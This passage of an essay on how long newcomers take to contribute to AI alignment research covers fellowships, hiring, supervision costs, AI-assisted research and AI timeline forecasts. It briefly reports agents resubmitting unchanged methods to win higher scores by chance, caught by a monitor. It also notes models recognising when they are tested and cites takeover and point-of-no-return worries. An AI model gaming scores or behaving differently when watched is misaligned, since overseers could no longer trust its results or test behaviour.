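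BlueDot likewise learned from its conversations that people who could own and lead work independently were the hardest to find. It describes a research lead as someone who has taken high-quality studies from question to publication, is a recognised expert and asks questions that open up new directions. A newcomer with one paper is a long way from this and needs supervision to get closer, but supervisors are scarce.

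A first paper is also weaker evidence in hiring than newcomers might expect. Employers told MATS that they learn more from having worked with a candidate, or from a trusted colleague's recommendation, than from publications. They said that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Some wanted to observe candidates for longer, while others proposed four-week trials, which would let them see four or five times as many people but produce less research. A month might show whether someone fits into a team, but it would presumably show even less about their independence.

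MATS sorts researchers into three types, which it defined in *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, its 2024 report on 31 earlier interviews.

| Type | What they do well | How they develop |
|---|---|---|
| Iterator | Run many experiments quickly, and use each result to choose the next | Six months or more of extra training for people hired from other fields |
| Connector | Link theory to experiments and develop new research directions | A long period of study and debate with experienced researchers |
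| Amplifier | Manage people and projects, or communicate research, with enough technical knowledge to follow it | Mostly ordinary work experience, plus time to learn about the field |

Omar's paper is the kind of evidence that would get him hired as an Iterator. Iterators can be useful while they are still learning. Some develop strong research taste and lead their own work, while others never lead a team. Inexperienced Connectors tend to contribute little for a long time, and one interviewee complained that there were already plenty of "idea guys" without very good ideas.

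The six months in the table apply to people who already have strong technical skills. The same report says that most people need years to develop the skills to contribute meaningfully. Selection explains much of a fellowship's short lag. With only ten weeks for research, MATS found it more reliable to choose applicants who were "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a very fast learner from scratch.

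In the 2025 interviews, technical organisations mostly wanted Iterators to work on existing research agendas, but a majority expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the day-to-day experiments. In 2024, few organisations wanted Connectors, and interviewees disagreed about what they would need later.

Interviews with employers may also understate the need for new ideas. One reader of the 2024 report compared asking organisations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many CEOs it wants. Most small safety organisations already have a founder with a research vision and are hiring people to carry it out. Someone with a different vision might have to start another organisation, and interviews can't cover organisations that don't exist yet.

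### What supervision costs

Supervisors are scarce partly because training a newcomer takes time from their own research. Suppose Sofia joins a team led by Ines. The table measures the value of Sofia's work by the hours Ines would have needed to do it. All the numbers are invented.

| Month | Hours Ines spends on Sofia | Value of Sofia's work, in Ines's hours | Net for the month | Running total |
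|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 5 | −35 | −35 |
| 2 | 32 | 12 | −20 | −55 |
| 3 | 24 | 20 | −4 | −59 |
| 4 | 20 | 30 | +10 | −49 |
| 5 | 16 | 40 | +24 | −25 |
| 6 | 16 | 50 | +34 | +9 |

Sofia produces something every month, but for the first three months the team would have got more done without her. In month 4 her work starts to save the team more time than it takes, and by month 6 the team has made up all the time it lost. If she left after three months, Ines would have lost 59 hours, or about a week and a half of full-time research, and Sofia's next employer would benefit from the training. Small teams therefore have a reason to let somebody else train beginners, even when the field would gain if they did it themselves.

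The example also shows why money doesn't remove the limit. Four newcomers starting together would need all 160 hours of Ines's time in the first month.

Fellowship mentors usually spend less time than Ines. Alex Turner and Alex Cloud, who run a MATS research group, say that Turner meets each fellow for about 45 minutes a week, or nine hours over a 12-week programme, not counting a weekly team lunch and occasional meetings with Cloud. They describe this as an unusually high investment for MATS. Mentors also spend time choosing fellows. For summer 2026, they invited 519 applicants to a work test or interview, about five for each of the roughly 100 mentors in a MATS cohort. If a mentor spent two hours on each applicant, selection would take about ten hours, more than Turner's weekly meetings with one fellow over the whole programme.

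Even so, supervising may be the best use of a senior researcher's time. In the comments on *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, a contributor to the report estimated that one manager lets an organisation hire five to ten more Iterators and is responsible for about half of the team's output. This holds only if the organisation couldn't hire those people without the manager. If the estimate is roughly right, a newcomer who learns to supervise also shortens the lag for several later newcomers.

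These managers needn't be outstanding researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published evidence on hiring, says research managers are particularly hard to find and suggests that some people who plan to do research could achieve more by managing it. Someone with years of management experience might therefore become useful sooner as a research manager than by starting again as a junior researcher.

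### How much experience employers want

80,000 Hours' *Survey results* summarises a 2025 survey of 38 people who run organisations working on advanced AI. Several said that a talented person, or someone who has spent one to three years building a relevant skill, may need only a BlueDot course or a fellowship to learn enough about AI to be hired. BlueDot's introductory strategy course takes 30 hours, so an experienced operations manager could be ready to apply within weeks.

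For policy jobs, the survey suggests that one to three years of policy experience is plenty. The respondents explicitly excluded technical AI research roles from this advice, and the survey gives no equivalent figure for researchers, so this range can't serve as an estimate of how long alignment researchers need. 80,000 Hours also concludes that people don't need ten years' experience or a niche skill set to contribute, which is easier to believe for policy or operations than for leading research.

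The respondents strongly recommended publishing projects, blog posts or software, because employers need to see that a candidate can do the work. Omar could publish a small project on a question of his own to show employers that he can come up with a research question, which his fellowship paper can't show.

### Waiting with the skills

People who have the skills can still wait months to be hired. The eight-month hiring process came up in 2026 interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and seven organisation leaders or talent specialists. One organisation had received 670 applications for a special-projects role, yet interviewees said jobs in the field often stayed open for months. Some described employers who would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person.

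Many of these applicants wanted jobs in operations, policy or communications, so their experience may not match that of researchers. But the MATS interviews suggest why research jobs might also stay open despite many applicants. A team with nobody free to supervise can't hire a promising beginner, even if it has to wait a long time for its ideal candidate. Some larger organisations did have capacity for more people but couldn't get internal approval for more posts.

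Rejected applicants often didn't learn why they had failed, so they couldn't tell whether to spend another six months training or apply elsewhere. Seven of the professionals reached a point where continuing no longer felt sustainable. If they leave for good, later surveys of the field won't include the time they spent waiting.

Competition for jobs may be getting worse. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. The technical field had about 600 full-time equivalents in 2025, after growing by roughly 100 a year since 2022. Some fellows already have jobs, work on policy, or will return to a PhD or do another fellowship, and the field has probably grown since the 600 were counted. But unless organisations are now hiring many times faster than before, a lot of this year's fellows will have to wait for a job or leave the field.

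The success of earlier fellows may therefore be a poor guide to newcomers' job prospects. MATS says about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. But according to the hiring review, this figure covers people who took part before 2025, and other fellowships may place fewer of their participants.

MATS's records also don't show how long its alumni waited to be hired. Its 2025 alumni survey recorded what kind of employer people had, but not when they were hired. The employer categories are hard to interpret. Among 18 respondents from the latest extension, MATS lists 94% at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI models), so most of them would have to count in both groups. These respondents were also still in the extension, or had only just begun it.

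Waiting for a research job can also delay a newcomer's independence as a researcher. Lena, the software engineer whose preprint appeared in month 22, started a research job in month 30. If she had discussed one idea a week with a mentor during those eight months, she would have heard judgements on about 35 ideas, whereas working alone on six-month projects, she would have finished only one project. She may have improved her programming or written more papers while she waited, but she probably got little better at choosing research questions.

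### Signs of independence

Nobody seems to have measured how long people take to go from entering alignment to leading their own research. The usual figure is five years, which Gleave gives in Gleave, Ortega and McGowan's *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024). He bases it on his experience rather than a sample, and the essay doesn't specify when the five years begin. A physicist with a doctorate and a second-year undergraduate are very unlikely to need the same amount of time.

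MATS reports that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups, which is some indirect evidence of how many become independent researchers. If this figure also refers to people who took part before 2025, it is about 30 of roughly 300 fellows. Founding an organisation takes a good deal of independence, but not always in research, since one co-founder may set the research agenda while another raises money and hires staff. The figure also leaves out alumni who lead projects inside companies, universities or existing non-profits. The share who have become independent researchers could therefore be lower or higher than 10%, and MATS doesn't say how long the founders took.

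Alumni who become mentors are perhaps a better sign, because established researchers have trusted them with other people's projects. Turner and Cloud report that Cloud joined their group as a fellow in summer 2024 and became a mentor about seven months later, when the next cohort started in January 2025, at first sharing the role with an experienced mentor. Another former member, Lisa Thiergart, became a research lead at MIRI after an earlier cohort. These examples come from a page for recruiting new fellows, which naturally features the group's most successful alumni.

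Marius Hobbhahn is also a MATS alum and mentor. He founded Apollo Research only about a year after his first safety research, but about eight years after he first read about the dangers of AI in 2015. Cloud's seven months likewise leave out all earlier training.

### The first independent grant in medicine

In medical research, a common sign that a scientist has become independent is winning a first R01 grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or one of a few equivalent grants. An R01 typically pays for several years of a scientist's own research programme. According to NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026), the median age at first award was 42 or 43 in every financial year from 2021 to 2025. For people with a PhD and no medical degree, it was 41.

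Antman, Gorelik and colleagues, in *Changes in the National Cancer Institute's R01 workforce* (2021), measured the time from the PhD to the first R01 grant among cancer researchers. The median was six years in 1990 and 12 in 2016. Including the PhD itself, the total is much longer than Gleave's five years.

An alignment researcher should expect to need far less time. An R01 supports a whole research programme, and many scientists choose their own questions for years before they win one, using smaller grants. In alignment, a person can lead a project without any grant in their own name. The 12 years also include postdoctoral training, finding an academic job, setting up a lab and waiting for reviewers, as well as any time spent outside academic research. Both sets of figures cover only people who eventually won a grant, so they have the same survivorship problem as the alignment data.

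The doubling is more informative than the total, because cancer researchers in 2016 can't plausibly have needed twice as long to learn to lead research as those in 1990. They were only slightly older when they finished their PhDs. Younger applicants succeeded about as often as older ones in each of the four years that Antman and colleagues compared. About two-thirds of the extra time came before scientists first applied. The study had no separate data on postdoctoral training or job searches, so it couldn't show which had grown longer. But a milestone that requires a suitable post can come years later even if people learn as fast as before.

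Funding rules can also change how many people reach independence. NIH counted 2,254 first-time recipients in 2024 and 1,735 in 2025, a fall of 23%. It attributes part of this to committing the full cost of more grants up front, which left less money for new ones that year. Some scientists who would have counted as independent under the old policy had to wait, though they were no less able to run a lab.

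## How AI assistance changes the lag

Most of the measured lags come from people who entered the field between 2021 and 2025. BlueDot's alumni took their course in 2022, and the oldest MATS cohort in the publication table started in January 2024. AI models could do much less of a researcher's work then. Someone who starts now can get AI help with nearly every task in a first project, so their lag may be shorter. But employers have the same tools and may expect more from a newcomer before they consider the work useful.

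### The parts that get shorter

In July 2025, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked Neel Nanda whether language models now let junior people reach the research frontier faster than they could have four years earlier. "Oh, so much," Nanda said. He thought models were poor at expert work but good at junior-level work, and so very useful to someone entering a field.

Nanda recommends that learners have the model test their grasp of concepts. He suggests asking for exercises, or explaining the whole paper to the model and asking what was wrong or missing. People often ask for a summary instead, and then can't tell whether they have understood the paper. Because models tend to flatter their users, he sometimes pretends that somebody else wrote the text and asks for brutal criticism. These methods can give a person studying alone some of the feedback that a course would provide.

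ARENA's surveys weakly suggest that AI assistance hasn't made self-study much faster. Participants' average estimate of how long they would have needed to learn the material alone fell by little more than a week between autumn 2025 and the two 2026 rounds. Most participants presumably knew how to study with a language model. However, the estimates are guesses from small groups.

Nanda's advice on using AI to write code depends on the person's goal. Someone who just needs a result can let an AI agent write and debug the program. Someone working through ARENA's exercises should write the code themselves and use the model only as a tutor, because otherwise they won't understand it. Models therefore save much more time on getting an experiment to run than on learning to program.

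Agents can also launch experiments and fix them when they crash, but training runs still take time and computing power. For drafting, Nanda dictates long, rambling notes and has a model turn them into text, criticise it and redraft it. The independent researcher who spent four months writing up a first workshop paper could probably have saved some of that time this way. But part of the delay came from strategic mistakes, which faster drafting doesn't prevent.

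All of this is a mentor's advice, and some of it is dated. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes a Stanford study by Owen Queen and James Zou that retested 50 widely cited findings about language models. Most had weakened substantially or no longer held within 15 months of publication. Nanda's interview is more than 16 months old, and his comparison of models to "not-very-competent interns" is out of date. His warning about learners who let a model write their code is about how people learn, so it may have lasted better.

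Even very good AI tools leave much of the lag unchanged. Suppose AI had halved the time that Lena, the hypothetical software engineer, spent on her first post, experiments and writing, but had not shortened any of her waits.

| Milestone | Original month | Month with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 4 | 2 |
| Start of fellowship | 15 | 15 |
| Preprint | 22 | 18½ |
| Workshop acceptance | 26 | 22½ |
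| Research job | 30 | 26½ |

With AI assistance, Lena reaches her first output in half the time, but she posts her preprint only 16% sooner and gets a job only 12% sooner. AI could in principle shorten the waits too. MATS already uses language models to screen applications, but people who applied for summer 2026 still waited four and a half months between applying and starting.

### What employers expect from juniors

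AI assistance may lengthen the lag, judging by interviews MATS Research held with hiring managers and research leads in late 2025. Some teams at frontier AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and teams were starting to use agents that build whole features on their own. Senior engineers got far more out of these tools than juniors did, because they noticed when a model had designed something badly and told it how to improve. Juniors often accepted the code and built on it until somebody had to rewrite it.

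A junior with an agent can therefore take up more of a supervisor's time than a junior without one. In the earlier example, Ines spent 40 hours on Sofia in the first month. If an agent triples the code Sofia submits, and Sofia can't tell which parts are bad, Ines has three times as much to check.

The organisations expected to need fewer juniors to carry out technical work within two to five years of the interviews, a period that runs from late 2027 to late 2030. They also expected to put more weight by then on research taste, strategic judgement, dealing with people and directing AI systems. Someone who decides to work on alignment in December 2026 and follows Lena's original calendar would start a first research job in June 2029, in the middle of that period.

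These are employers' expectations, and they could be wrong. When a reader asked whether MATS had checked how well the forecasts in its 2024 report held up, the respondent said it had not done so formally. The respondent had the impression that labs still wanted Iterators, the people who run experiments quickly, but expected AI to largely replace those skills in a few years. In the respondent's view, labs were therefore looking for Iterators with extreme research taste, or for people who could also develop new directions.

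Models can't yet fully replace junior staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Epoch's work isn't alignment research, but some of it probably resembles what junior alignment researchers do.

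Fellowships have begun to test applicants' judgement directly. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, about 394 of the roughly 600 empirical applicants who reached the third stage for summer 2026 took a test in which they assessed a hypothetical research direction. Assessors had a separate label, "Cheated", for applicants who misused AI tools. A working replication of a published experiment used to be good evidence that an applicant could program and persist. It is weaker evidence today because an AI agent can produce much of the replication, so newcomers may need longer to show what they can do.

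### Automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report the clearest case of AI doing work that might once have made a good first project. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs), deception, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). They then asked teams of AI agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, to train each behaviour out of small open models.

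Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings on a forum before trying again.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's performance and a perfect score. A method that raised a model from 40% to 70% on a benchmark closed half the gap. They combined the results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall, however well it did on the others. They also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

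The agents made progress on all ten behaviours. Their top-ranked methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, which makes it less likely that they had just learned to game the score. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the ten behaviours. They averaged 2.5 years in technical AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten behaviours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's abilities. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the best human idea.

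Five agents cost about $4 an hour each, or about $170 in total for 8.6 hours, excluding the computing power for training. A researcher paid $150 an hour cost $1,200 for a full eight hours.

The contest favoured the agents. Each researcher submitted an idea without seeing any results, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at frontier labs, with more time and resources, might have produced better ideas.

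Another test examined whether the agents needed human direction by comparing thirty runs that began from a researcher's idea with thirty that began from a direction the agents chose. The two groups did about equally well. However, all the agents had read papers by human researchers, so this shows only that the choice of starting point made little difference.

The 28 researchers were well past their first papers. A newcomer who proposes to make a small model less sycophantic is now competing with a system that can beat the first ideas of researchers like these in about a working day. The project may still be a good way to learn, but the field would gain little from the result.

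People still had to choose the behaviours, check that the benchmarks were sound and catch the agents when they cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, most of which an agent had resubmitted unchanged to get a higher score by chance. Chen Yueh-Han did this work as part of Anthropic's fellowship, so a fellow can still write an important paper by building the system that runs the experiments.

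### Judging what to study

AI models do much worse at telling which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this with proposals for AI safety research. A model wrote the proposals, mostly in response to questions derived from 93 real projects that researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellows. Experienced safety researchers scored each proposal from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers were strongly confident.

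The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' favourite in 60% of the pairs. Researchers who had not taken part in the discussion would have picked it in an estimated 77%.

Even the top score of 60% may be partly luck, because a model guessing at random would score that high about one time in 25, and Baig and colleagues tested many models. Scores ranged from about 41% to 60%, and with 92 pairs, each is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the test can't reliably rank the models. Still, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of carrying out tasks independently. If general ability were enough to make a model a good judge of research, those two should have scored well above chance.

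Readers objected that the comparison was unfair to the models because the researchers could talk to each other and the models couldn't. One reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither they nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. One of *TASTE*'s creators accepted in a reply on its discussion page that it would be fairer to say the models had lost to "pairs of researchers, after a discussion stage".

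Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely above chance. This matters for newcomers because Adam Gleave's case for the PhD relies on students learning to predict what experienced researchers will say about an idea. If those researchers often disagree, a student with one mentor will partly be learning that mentor's opinions. Agreement reached 77% on pairs with a wide gap in scores, so the problem is smaller when one idea is much better than the other.

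### Work with a clear score

Together, the two studies suggest that agents can beat experienced people when a computer can score each attempt within an hour, but can't yet reliably judge which safety research is worth starting. According to the reply on the TASTE page, nobody knows how well research taste will carry over from areas where results are easy to verify to areas where they are hard to verify.

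Two other tests from autumn 2026 fit this distinction. In *TasteVal* (2026), models designed experiments for a fixed research problem, and the best model did better than human experts. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

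In *IdeaTaste* (2026), AI models did better at finding a broad research direction than at turning it into a plan. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with what people in the same fields published in 2026. The models took up many of the same tasks and methods as the human researchers, but they rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches and reached only 18% of the human level at matching ideas. However, the test scored proposals by their resemblance to what people did, so a model with a better plan than anyone in the field would have received no credit for it.

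A newcomer's work isn't necessarily safe from automation just because it involves choosing topics or designing studies. The safest work is probably where nobody can tell for months whether a decision was right.

### First output and independence

AI almost certainly shortens the time to a first output of any kind, since a beginner with an agent can post a small experiment within days. The time to a first useful output could get shorter or longer, because newcomers learn and write faster but the simplest useful projects are disappearing. Some new ones are replacing them. Chen and colleagues point out that agents can't work on a failure that has no benchmark, so a newcomer could build a benchmark for a newly noticed behaviour.

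The programmes' records don't show which effect is larger, because older MATS cohorts had more time to publish before MATS counted their papers. But papers have public dates, so MATS could calculate the share of each cohort that published within a year of starting. If AI assistance helps a lot, that share should be higher in cohorts that had good coding agents, although changes in admissions or programme length could also raise it.

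Faster feedback might shorten the lag to independence. In the earlier example, after three years of six-month projects, about a third of researchers with good judgement looked mediocre and about a sixth of those with poor judgement looked good. If agents cut each project to a month, a researcher could finish twelve in a year. About a fifth of those with good judgement would then have four or fewer successes, and about a sixth of those with poor judgement would have five or more. One year of results would therefore be a better guide to a researcher's judgement than three years were before.

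That calculation works only for projects with a clear result. It also assumes that people learn as much from experiments an agent runs as from experiments they run themselves. Nanda's advice on code suggests they may not, at least while they are learning the basics.

Newcomers could also take longer to become independent if employers hire fewer juniors, because many researchers learn to choose questions on the job, supervised by a senior colleague. Nanda told Wiblin that a PhD is often better than an industry team for learning to set a research agenda, since students have more freedom. With fewer junior posts, more people may have to learn this skill at a university or on their own.

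The existing data don't show which of these effects will be larger. TASTE could help, because both people and models can take it. A fellowship could give newcomers the 92 pairs when they arrive and again when they leave, to see whether their judgement has moved closer to that of experienced researchers. It could also compare fellows who handed most of their experiments to agents with those who did more of the work themselves.

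## Forecasts of transformative AI set beside the lags

Someone who starts training today could publish a first alignment paper within about two years, or finish an American PhD in about six. Whether that is soon enough depends on when AI can do the same research better, or becomes so powerful that further research comes too late. Current forecasts range from 2027 to about 2050, partly because forecasters are predicting different milestones.

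### The newest forecasts

The latest dates come from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers, given between 20 April and 11 May 2026, to a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI). For the panel, AGI meant a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

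The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 median assumes that AGI arrives this century, so quoting it without that assumption makes AGI sound nearer than the experts think it is. If there is an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century, and half of that chance falls by 2050, the chance by 2050 is 40%. By the same calculation, the chance reaches 50% in about 2057. These estimates are rough because they combine medians from separate questions.

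On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did, and a roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039. So AI could become transformative (change society on the scale of the industrial revolution) before AGI, while people are still better at some office jobs.

The AI Futures Project, a small research non-profit led by former OpenAI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, gives much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human team without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That milestone is close to the panel's AGI, so different definitions explain only part of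 the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

The November forecast relies heavily on a report by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model. Lifland and colleagues projected the trend forward in several ways and got dates between February 2027 and mid-2028.

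The true uncertainty is probably wider than that range. The methods share much of their evidence, including Anthropic staff's estimates of how much AI speeds up their own work. METR also said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At 1.3 times, much of the reason for moving the forecast would disappear. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusion.

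Other forecasts for the automation of AI research are a little later. Six weeks before the November forecast, Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, gave it about a 50% chance by the end of 2028. Earlier in the year, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the chance of full automation by the same date at just under 30%, up from about 15%. In February, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gave the date in its title.

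In mid-November, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a superhuman AI researcher was somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027. But Mowshowitz would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The same post reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months.

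Company leaders also expect major advances soon. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, which is only weeks away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6%, using its own more precise definition. In September, 22 researchers, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, wrote a joint paper on automated AI research. They think that within two years AI could carry out most complex AI research projects that now take people months, according to Jeong (2026) in the Korean news site iNews24. As evidence of the trend, the article reports that the share of research and development tasks at Anthropic that AI finished with people only supervising rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

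### How recent forecasts have turned out

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but Benjamin Todd thinks anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have predicted progress pretty well.

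Some of the errors were very large. In August 2025, Todd forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and that it would score 97% in 2030. Models reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026.

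The panel that gave the 2050 date has also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In the same survey, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 a model would complete software tasks that take a human expert up to 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a more favorable account of forecasters' accuracy. The median forecast in its survey was 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on a test of AI research tasks. But their forecasts were 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test and about 13 points too low on simple computer use, so their larger errors were underestimates, as Todd describes.

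Forecasters have sometimes expected AI to advance faster than it did. In 2025, Kokotajlo's team published a detailed scenario called *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, which they later revised to about 75%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, marks four of the five settled predictions it tracks as missed. Three of those four came from company leaders, who predicted that by the end of 2025 AI would write 90% of code (Dario Amodei), AI agents would join the workforce (Sam Altman), and AI would be smarter than any human (Elon Musk).

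The site features the loudest predictions, so its failure rate is weak evidence about forecasts in general. Amodei's prediction may also have come true late, at least at AI companies. By May 2026, AI wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic's developers approved, and in September Kokotajlo told the Senate that AI writes almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. A delay of this size fits Todd's rule for interpreting company leaders' predictions.

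This record is a good reason to expect AGI before 2050, but it doesn't show how much earlier, partly because forecasts, like careers, are subject to censoring. A 2054 forecast can be proved too late as soon as the event happens, as seems to have occurred in mathematics, but nobody can prove it too early until 2054. Anyone who scores long-range forecasts now will therefore find more that were too slow than too fast. Censoring also affects, less strongly, the forecasts for the end of 2026 that Todd scored in October, but it can't explain a gap as wide as 32% against 94%.

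Forecasters were also more accurate about economic effects than about capabilities. Todd notes that most of them expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. The panel's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform people across whole occupations at a reasonable price, which could take much longer than scoring well on a benchmark. But the panel answered before METR's report and the autumn's AI results in mathematics, and might well give earlier dates today.

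### The date that matters to a newcomer

Alignment research is one of the occupations in which AGI would have to outperform professionals. AI could do so in alignment research years before it does in the last of the other occupations, so the panel's date is closer to a latest date for automated alignment research than to an estimate of when it will happen. Even when AI meets the definition of AGI, people could still be better at a tenth of the tasks, which might include choosing research questions.

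The automation of AI research in general is a closer match, but alignment research could take longer to automate. AI agents do best when a computer can score their attempts, as it can for much of the work of making models more capable. In Baig and colleagues' test, models were worse than experts at judging proposals for safety research. A company could therefore automate most of its research and still need people to decide which alignment work is worth doing.

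It might also need people to check the results. Kokotajlo warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests will soon be almost no evidence of how they will behave in new situations. If so, a company couldn't simply trust alignment research by an AI whose own alignment was in doubt. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Brendan Halstead thought it plausible that such problems would also slow the automation of coding.

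But human research could also stop mattering before AI is any good at alignment research. Mowshowitz distinguishes the date when AI takes over AI research from the "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Lifland and colleagues say companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. If a company used a misaligned one to build the next AIs, even an excellent paper by a newcomer a year later might come too late to help.

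None of these forecasts gives a date for the automation of alignment research or for the point of no return. Newcomers have to use forecasts of other milestones, and their own deadline may come before or after them.

### Why a median is not a deadline

A forecaster whose median is 2029 thinks the milestone is as likely to come after 2029 as before it. Thomas Woodside thinks recruiting undergraduates wouldn't matter if AGI were five years away. That makes sense if the date is certain, but if five years is only the median, someone who needs six years to train could still finish in time.

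The simplest way to calculate the chance that a lag of *L* years ends before transformative AI arrives is to assume that arrival is equally likely in every year, provided it hasn't happened yet. Let *s* be the chance of getting through one year without it. The chance of getting through *L* years is then *s*^L. If the median arrival date is *m* years from now, *s*^m = 1/2, so *s* = 2^(−1/m) and the chance that the lag ends first is 2^(−L/m).

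With a median of three years, for example, *s* is 0.794, so the chance of arrival is about 21% a year. Someone who needs two years has a 0.794 × 0.794 = 63% chance of finishing before it arrives. In Woodside's case, with a median of five years and a lag of six, the chance of finishing in time is 44%.

The table applies the formula to three lags.

| Median time to arrival | Lag of nine months | Lag of two years | Lag of six years |
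|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 59% | 25% | 2% |
| 3 years | 84% | 63% | 25% |
| 10 years | 95% | 87% | 66% |
| 21 years | 98% | 94% | 82% |

Half of MATS fellows have a publication within roughly nine months of starting the fellowship. About two years after recruitment, Lena, who took the fellowship route, had a first preprint, and Ana, who did a PhD, had a first alignment paper. An American computer science PhD takes about six years from starting or applying to receiving the degree.

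A one-year median roughly matches the November forecast for a superhuman AI researcher, and a three-year median is close to Patel's date for superintelligence. The superforecasters' median for AGI is about 21 years away. The ten-year row is for someone who expects a date between the two early forecasts and the superforecasters' median.

The choice of route matters far more if transformative AI is near. Compared with the nine-month lag, the six-year lag lowers the chance of finishing before it arrives by 16 percentage points if the median forecast is 21 years, and by 59 points if it is three years.

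The starting point also matters more when the median is short. For the summer 2026 MATS fellows, counting from the application deadline instead of the start of the fellowship lengthens the lag from nine months to about 14. With a one-year median, that reduces the chance from 59% to 45%.

The six-year column doesn't fit every PhD student. If the median time to transformative AI is three years, Ana, who worked on alignment throughout her PhD, has a 63% chance of publishing her first alignment paper before it arrives, but only about a 25% chance of finishing her degree by then. Ben, who studied computer vision first, took more than seven years to publish on alignment, and a newcomer who took as long would have about a 19% chance of publishing in time.

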